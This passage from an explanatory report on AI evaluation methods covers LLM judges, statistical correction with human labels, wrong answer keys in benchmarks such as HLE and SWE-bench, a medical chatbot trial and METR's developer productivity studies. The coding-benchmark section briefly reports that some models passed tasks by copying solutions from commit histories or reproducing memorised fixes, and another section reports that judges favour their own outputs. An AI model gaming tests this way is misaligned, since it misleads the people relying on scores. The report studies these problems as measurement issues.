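A second reliance task, which used written biographies, failed because the models could classify the biographies so accurately without help that advice and explanations could do little to improve their results. The task was therefore a poor test of whether explanations help, and this problem will get worse as models improve. Kenny and colleagues reported the task separately from their main results.

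Stand-ins therefore look most useful early on, for narrowing dozens of possible explanations to a few worth testing on people. They work best when the explanations are very different and the task is hard for the model. Researchers usually can't tell in advance whether the differences will be large for people, which limits how far they can trust the result without a human study.

### The case for replacing people

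The strongest arguments for automatic judges are price and speed. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a cheap model can make 19,500 pairwise judgements in under an hour for less than $7. They estimate that the same work would take humans about 100 days and cost about $82,000.

The 100-day estimate assumes one person working around the clock, so 30 people could do the job in about two working weeks. Comparing two systems also rarely requires 19,500 human judgements. The team collected that many because it tested every pair of six answers to 650 questions in both orders. Still, each judgement costs $4.20 from a person and a small fraction of a cent from the model, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

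They also argue that people are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, graduate students' verdicts failed to match 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model they tested. This comparison is unfair to people because each model judged both orders itself, while two different students judged the two orders, so the 33% includes ordinary differences of opinion. Even so, GPT-5-Chat's verdicts failed to match 44% of the time.

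On some tasks, LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether chatbot responses broke a specific rule. The LLM judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items and found that 27 of the models reached human-level agreement.

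A model can do better than the people a team could realistically recruit. GPT-4o's recipe ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical individual's. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to find the winner reliably for 22 of 23 pairs of systems, while eight of the pairs required at least 50 human votes. Few crowdworkers could mark answers to expert-level exam questions as accurately as the models, even when given the correct answers.

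Automatic judges are also easier to reuse. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts judged AI performance on executives' decisions, points out that adding newer models to such a study becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. An LLM judge can score a new system a year later under the same instructions. However, Bavaresco and colleagues warn that a company may change or withdraw a commercial model in the meantime. A downloadable model avoids this problem.

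These findings support using an LLM judge for most of the routine work, but only on tasks where someone has recently compared it with competent people. The same kind of judge can be excellent on one task and useless on another.

### Bias towards a model's own text

Companies often use language models to judge other language models, including their own. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them. The comparison with human votes largely accounts for the possibility that a model's own responses really are better.

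The bias can extend to other models from the same company. Han and Kim found that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured their own provider's systems more than voters did, while Haiku favoured them less. Choosing a judge from an unrelated company is sensible but does not guarantee neutrality, since GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured systems from Anthropic, a competitor of its maker.

Researchers can look for this bias by checking which systems benefit from the judge's mistakes. *AuthTrace* (2026) compared an LLM judge with one annotator on 200 answers and found that their disagreements did not systematically favour any system. One annotator provides limited evidence, but this check is more useful than a high agreement score when a paper mainly claims that one system beats another.

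### Checking a judge against weak human labels

A comparison with people can also mislead when the people are unreliable, as many of the repeated human evaluations were. Suppose 10% of the hospital's summaries contain a wrong dose and crowdworkers accept them all because they read well. An LLM judge that misses every wrong dose will agree with the crowdworkers 100% of the time. A judge that catches every wrong dose will agree only 90% of the time, so the hospital will choose the worse judge.

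In Han and Kim's study, Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, agreed with voters more than the company's two larger models did. Haiku may be the better judge, or the larger models may notice errors that casual users miss; Han and Kim don't say which. Agreement with voters is what matters for predicting what users will like, but someone would have to check the disputed answers to find out which model judges accuracy best.

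The same doubt applies to Bavaresco and colleagues' finding that models agree more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that models and non-experts may both rely on surface features of a text. If so, a judge tested against crowdworkers would look best on the tasks where experts are most needed.

A practical remedy is to have experts review the items on which the judge and the first group of people disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Reviewing the sample can reveal errors that the people and the judge share, which never show up as disagreements.

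### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines cheap automatic labels with a few good human ones. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that the judge is biased, using human labels to measure the bias, and correcting for it.

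corrected mean = judge's mean on all items + (human mean − judge's mean) on the human-labelled items

Suppose an LLM judge checks 10,000 of the hospital's summaries and accepts 82%. Doctors then check a random sample of 200:

| | Doctors accept | Doctors reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 146 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 28 |

The doctors accept 152 of the 200 (76%) and the judge accepts 166 (83%), so the judge's rate is 7 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 82% − 7% = 75%.

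Its uncertainty has two parts. The correction depends on only 200 summaries. For each summary, the difference between the doctors' verdict and the judge's is −1 (20 times), +1 (6 times) or 0, which gives a variance of 26/200 − 0.07², or about 0.125. The judge's mean has a variance of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148, but it is spread over 10,000 summaries:

standard error = √(0.125/200 + 0.148/10,000) ≈ 0.025

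The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 70% to 80%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 summaries | 82% | 81–83% |
| Doctors alone, 200 summaries | 76% | 70–82% |
| Judge corrected by doctors | 75% | 70–80% |

The judge's own interval is very narrow and in the wrong place. The corrected interval is a little narrower than the one from the doctors' labels alone. Without the judge, the hospital would need about 285 doctors' labels instead of 200 to get the same precision, so using the judge saves a useful but modest 30% of the doctors' work.

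Increasing the number of automatic labels to a million would reduce the margin only from 5.0 points to 4.9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. A better judge would improve precision much more. If it disagreed with the doctors on only eight of the 200 summaries, four in each direction, the result would be as precise as one from about 850 doctors' labels.

A poor judge can make the answer less precise than human evaluation alone. In this example, the hospital would do better to ignore the judge if disagreements affected more than 18% of summaries and were about equally common in both directions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a related correction can beat human evaluation alone when the judge is accurate enough. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the system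 it evaluates, correcting its bias cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The method assumes that the 200 summaries are a random sample of the 10,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that with random sampling, the corrected estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. If the doctors check only short letters, and the judge makes more mistakes on long ones, the correction will be too small. It can also be too small if the hospital reuses last year's 200 labels after changing the tool, because the new version may make errors that the judge is worse at spotting.

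To compare two versions, the hospital needs a random human-labelled sample from each. It cannot measure the judge's bias on version A and subtract it from version B's score, since the bias may differ between the two. It can save some effort by using the same letters for both.

Sometimes the hospital only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a set limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to estimate how often the judge catches bad outputs and how often it wrongly flags good ones. They then adjust the limit to allow for the judge's errors and the uncertainty in these estimates. Their test is less likely than prediction-powered inference to confirm that a good system meets the limit, but it shows the team what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

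None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels. The 75% is an estimate of the share of the 10,000 summaries that these doctors would have accepted, so if they overlook one wrong dose in five, the corrected figure will include summaries with the errors they missed.

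## Manual checks of test data

Automatic scoring depends on people because a program marks answers by comparing them with a key, and someone had to decide what the key should be. The key can be a label for each photograph, the correct option for each exam question or, in a coding benchmark, a set of tests that new code must pass. Where the key is wrong, the program counts right answers as mistakes, and the error is not visible in the final percentage.

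### How a manual check works

Suppose the hospital also tests its letter tool on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, such as which dose of warfarin a letter prescribes, and a clerk wrote the key. A manual check could go like this:

1. The team draws a random sample of 100 questions.
2. Two doctors answer each question without seeing the key, since a doctor who sees the proposed answer first may simply accept it.
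3. Where the doctors disagree with each other or with the key, a third doctor goes back to the letter and decides.
4. The team corrects the wrong keys and removes questions that have no single right answer.
5. It rescores every model, because a score under the new key is not comparable with one under the old key.

If the doctors find six wrong answer keys in the 100 questions they check, the estimated error rate for the whole test is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%. That is precise enough to decide whether to check the other 900 questions, which probably contain about 54 more wrong keys.

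*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models make decisions that fit a given character, had three experts who had not worked on the benchmark answer 176 of its questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept every keyed answer. If these judgments are right, finding no errors in 176 questions suggests a true error rate below 2%. However, the fourth expert could see the keyed answers, which makes approval more likely.

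### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share e of the keys are wrong, a model that truly answers a share a of the questions correctly will score:

score = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)q

The first term covers right answers that the key marks as right. The second covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key, which they do with probability q. With four options, a wrong answer chosen at random matches the wrong key a third of the time. If 6% of the hospital's keys are wrong and the tool answers 98% of the questions correctly, it scores:

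0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.02 × 1/3 ≈ 0.92

The model loses 7.8 points, 6.0 from wrong answer keys and 1.9 from real mistakes. Someone who read through the answers marked wrong would find about three wrong keys for every real mistake.

The formula assumes that a model is just as likely to answer correctly when the key is wrong as when it is right. If this holds for every model, the ranking stays correct, as it does with an LLM judge that makes mistakes at the same rate for every system. Each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.92 points to the score, and a perfect model scores only 94%.

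Wrong keys can distort rankings when some models match them more often than others. Suppose a second tool also answers 98% of the correctly keyed questions correctly, but gives the key's wrong answer on half of the rest, perhaps because the test was in its training data. It scores 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.5, or 95.1%, and beats the perfect model, which scores 94%. With 6% of the keys wrong, this effect can never exceed six points, so it could not reverse the order of two models whose true accuracies are 60% and 80%. But when both models are close to 100%, it can easily account for a lead of one or two points.

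Chance also matters at that level. On 1,000 questions, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points even if the answer key has no errors. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench* and found that most do not report the statistical significance of their results.

### Label errors in older test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to choose which items people should check. The method flags items for which a model confidently predicts a label other than the given one, allowing for how often people confuse the two classes. Five crowdworkers then looked at each flagged item, except in the two largest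 datasets, where they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. The researchers kept the original label if at least three of the five workers agreed with it.

About half of the flagged items were errors. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. In ImageNet, probably the best-known image benchmark, the crowdworkers confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 images, or 6%.

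Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowdworkers' five. They also found problems in 16% of the images that the method had not flagged, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. But in more than half of those unflagged images with problems, the given label was right and a second label also fitted, for example because the photograph showed two objects. If such images are excluded, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

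Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking almost reversed when the models were tested only on images that had a clear correction. NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the dataset's systematic errors, which would break the independence assumption. The method may explain some of the reversal, because another model, ResNet-50, helped to choose these images and suggested the corrections, which could favour similar models.

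Gema and colleagues later manually relabelled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that became a standard test of language models, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so errors in the answer key could account for many of the points they still lose.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a harder test because models were scoring highly on MMLU. They describe its 2,500 questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. Human reviewers then assessed the questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

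Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 85% of the others but never match a wrong key. The filter then keeps about 143 of the 950 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 26%. The 5% is made up, but HLE's filter was about this strict, keeping some 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts.

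The image benchmark ImageNet-Hard collects images that models tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about 41% of the labels were wrong in the part of the benchmark that a person checked directly.

Before releasing HLE, the organisers had students from top American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. They used the results to remove or revise other questions with similar faults, then repeated this with a new sample. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, an outside group, estimated about 30% for chemistry and biology. The organisers' own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as faulty.

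The rule for settling disagreements therefore explains some of the gap. The organisers argue that a single reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that proves the answer key correct. That is plausible for questions this obscure, but their obscurity also means that few people can confirm the key.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, and 1,143 passed after revision. The other 689 remain uncertain.

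Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so it does not follow that only 668 questions had correct keys. The next table compares models' scores on HLE's text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only those where the question or answer changed.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
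|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained about a quarter as much on the full set as on the changed questions, so roughly a quarter of the text items must have had a new question or answer. The overall ranking stayed the same except that a tie for fourth place disappeared, but GPT-5.2 came within five points of Gemini after trailing by seven.

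The gains may be somewhat overstated. Models helped find the faulty questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answer keys could favour answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, though Qwen gained no more than rival models.

One of their corrections replaced an answer that an engineer could reasonably defend. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were identical. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The revised answer is "always", because the question was about the algorithm.

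### Coding benchmarks

In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a real software problem and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests, mostly written by the project's own programmers, check the fix. Some of these tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely used to compare models.

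By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

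The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and nobody rechecked the other 362. If those 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%.

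However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from release notes published after the real fix. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of original solutions or task descriptions from memory. A model that has memorised the fix can pass an unfair test, so scores on the flawed tasks partly reflected whether a model had seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

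In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI retracts that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the same tasks. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

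The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Memorisation could explain some of these passes, but some tests also accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Better tests alone would not prevent this copying.

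The way each team chose the items has a large effect on the error rates:

| Benchmark | Items checked | Checkers | Faulty among those checked | Faulty in the whole benchmark | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 flagged by a model | Crowdworkers | 54% | 6%, or about 20% after expert review | Almost none overall |
| HLE, organisers' audit | Sample of 200 | Students, with question authors and organisers | 15% | 15% | Not reported |
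| HLE, Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts and models | About a quarter of text questions | About a quarter of text questions | One tie broken |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | Engineers | 59% | At least 16% | Not reported |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | Engineers | 87% | At least 34% | Not reported |

Where researchers rescored the models, the overall rankings changed little. Wrong answer keys have so far been a bigger problem for answering other questions, such as how much of a test models can pass or whether they have stopped improving.

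### Errors that people and models miss

Models can quickly search a large test set for possible errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers gave language models 73 multiple-choice statistics questions and reread every question on which at most one model's answer matched the answer key. They found that the key was wrong for two questions, both from a high-school exam. The other questions they reread were hard or depended on an image or another question.

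*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of answers. A question is suspicious if strong models fail it more often than weak ones. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of those it did not flag.

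Wrong labels can help reveal that a model was trained on the test data. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels detected in a benchmark, while similar models agreed with 38%. The first model's training data may have included the benchmark.

Searches of this kind cannot find a wrong key that matches the models' answers, and models also miss more ordinary errors. The AI judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that the human annotator found. The experts' figures for ImageNet imply that confident learning missed about two thirds of the plainly wrong labels. In SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

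People make different mistakes from models. Northcutt and colleagues' crowdworkers chose between the given label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. They accepted the suggestion more often than the experts did, often on images where the experts thought neither label was right. Three engineers checked each task for SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 flawed tasks were still included. Checkers struggle to imagine every valid solution that a test might reject, but they notice the problem much more easily when a model has written such a solution. Models' attempts are therefore useful evidence for human checkers, provided that people also check a random sample of the items no model flagged.

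### What papers report about their labels

Outside well-known benchmarks, readers often cannot tell who labeled the data. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 that applied machine learning in fields from medicine to the humanities. Of these, 141 built a new classifier, and 103 of those used human labels. More than half of the 103 only reused existing datasets, which left 45 with new human labels.

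| Detail | Share of the 45 papers with no information |
|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 42% |
| What instructions the labellers had | 49% |
| Whether several people labelled the same item | 69% |
| How the labellers were compensated | 69% |
| Whether the labellers had any training | 84% |

Only six papers (13%) said that more than one person had labelled each item, and three of those reported how well the labellers agreed. The sample is old, and with 45 papers, each percentage could be off by up to 15 points. Even so, the gaps in reporting are large enough to suggest that many readers could not judge the labels.

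These labels were mostly training data, but the test set often comes from the same data, so a model that learns a systematic flaw is marked correct for reproducing it. Geiger and colleagues recall a classifier that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with very high accuracy. The criminals' photographs were mugshots and the others came from professional networking profiles, so critics argued that it had learned to detect smiles. Relabelling would not have helped, because each label could be correct, so someone had to check where the photographs came from.

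### Why dataset creators skip the check

In 2022, Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 creators of prominent datasets for *Building Better Datasets* (2024). Several recommended looking through the data by hand, but they also described obstacles. One was scale, since nobody can inspect all of the billions of images in a collection such as LAION-5B.

Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so size is a weaker excuse for not checking them by hand. Northcutt and colleagues' crowdworkers needed about 38 hours to check all the flagged ImageNet images at five seconds per judgement, which would cost less than $600 at $15 an hour. If two experts each reviewed all 50,000 images at 67 seconds per image, they would need about 1,860 hours in total. Expert-level questions are even harder to check, because checking one can mean solving a research problem, and the few people who can do it are expensive.

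Responsibility is also unclear. Different people collect, label and clean the data, so no single person can vouch for every step, and the creators had no shared guidelines to follow. Responsibility becomes even less clear after release, because other teams copy the labels, including the errors, into new benchmarks. A team that corrects its own copy can no longer compare its scores with published ones, so it has a good reason to leave known errors in place. Reuel and colleagues recommend that every benchmark have a named contact and a working channel for reporting problems. HLE's organisers went further by paying people to report errors and planning a version they will keep updating.

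The creators also said that the field undervalues data work. One described making datasets as "just something people do", and some saw it as a dull step towards a new model. They welcomed the NeurIPS conference's separate track for datasets and benchmarks because it gives such work more recognition. Orr and Crawford contacted 47 people, and these are the views of the 18 who agreed to talk. Nobody has measured how often each obstacle stops a check.

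AI companies have a reason to audit a benchmark once their models stop improving on it, since errors in the answer key may be lowering their scores. They have less reason to look for errors that raise them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not show how many of the tasks o3 reliably passed had tests too weak to catch a bad solution.

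## Trials with people using the systems

A benchmark only shows what a model can do by itself, even if the answer key is perfect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to tell it, understand the reply and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested three language models alone and then gave them to members of the public.

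### Medical advice from a chatbot

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

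Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants each did up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

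| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from the model groups |

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, and the 48% follows from that ratio. So on this measure, people did better without the models.

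The result for the course of action is less conclusive. With 600 responses in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points, so it could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points.

### Where the conversations broke down

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the whole scenario, but only 66–73% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. On average, the rate was about 26 points lower in conversations than with the whole scenario, and at least another 34 points lower in the final answers.

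Part of the first loss occurred because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A participant whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was.

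Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One of them also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, because patients often don't know which details matter.

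The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than they would have by picking from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring may somewhat overstate the models' performance, since one matching condition was enough for a correct score and a model can easily list several.

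Professionals can have similar trouble using AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did with or without its help. In another, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and the model alone outperformed both groups.

### What benchmarks and simulated patients missed

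Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and had the models answer them without users. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But in several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

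The team also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. In 300 simulated conversations, these patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

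The simulation did not even reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated and real results were weakly related for choosing a course of action and unrelated for naming conditions. Kenny and colleagues had more encouraging results when they used models as stand-ins in studies of explanations, but that task is quite different from standing in for a patient, which requires leaving out the same symptoms that real patients leave out. Newer models may be better at this, though a team would need data from real people to find out.

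Bean and colleagues' experiment was also partly a simulation. Participants received £2.25 to imagine symptoms they did not have. Worry may make real patients more careful, or it may make them think less clearly. They would also know things about their pain that a written scenario cannot convey.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and they may well ask better questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks will lead to better results for users. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how today's chatbots affect patients, though they still give good reason not to infer those effects from exam scores.

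### Developers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about whether a system helps them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they already knew well. METR paid them $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in total at an average of two hours per task.

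The developers listed their tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most developers who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
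| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 with AI, and the developers believed it had taken 80.

Screen recordings show that the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also had an average of five years' experience with their projects, so they knew many things that the AI did not. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

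The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time. Results could vary more in other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect differs between trials as much as effects in medicine and economics do, in which case the result of a repeat trial could range from 55% less time to 193% more.

The evidence that the developers misjudged the tools' effect is stronger than the evidence that the tools slowed them down. Even the low end of the interval, 2% more time, is far from the 20% saving they reported, so a satisfaction survey would have made the tools look effective.

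More recent surveys are hard to interpret for the same reason. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work, and the median answer was that they worked three times as fast. Questions about the value of their work had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees, who presumably knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Why the follow-up became unreliable

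METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) concluded that these estimates were probably too low and that the trial did not reliably measure how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. They are probably the ones who gain most from AI, or at least expect to, so their absence makes the average benefit look smaller.

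Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the other six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it. The measured saving is then only 8%. Random assignment cannot correct this because the withheld tasks never entered the trial.

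METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Low pay is most likely to deter the developers who find AI most useful, because they lose the most by giving it up. Their absence again makes AI look less helpful than it is.

Some developers did not finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be slowest, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is, so this probably biases the result in the same direction.

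Using several AI agents at once caused a different problem, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. Counting the whole period would overstate the time spent with AI, but counting only the time spent writing the prompt might leave out time spent monitoring the agent.

Comparing completion times is fair only if the finished work is equally good, and some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

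### Comparing two models on one task

METR's later redesign avoids most of these problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published on 30 November 2026, all participants had access to AI and did the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed them eight hours of active work.

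People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to give up AI, so its keenest users had less reason to refuse to take part. Participants did not choose the tasks, so they could not hold any back. Counting only active human time also makes it easier to account for agents that work in the background.

The new design, however, measures only how much better one model is than another, not how much AI helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with an easily measured goal, so the figure could be quite different for research with vaguer aims.

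### Whether explanations help people decide

Studies of explanations have found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), Kim, Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 271 crowdworkers match documents with help from a model. Standard explanations of the model's output lowered their accuracy, while aids designed for the task raised it. Participants' opinions about which information was useful did not match its effect on their results.

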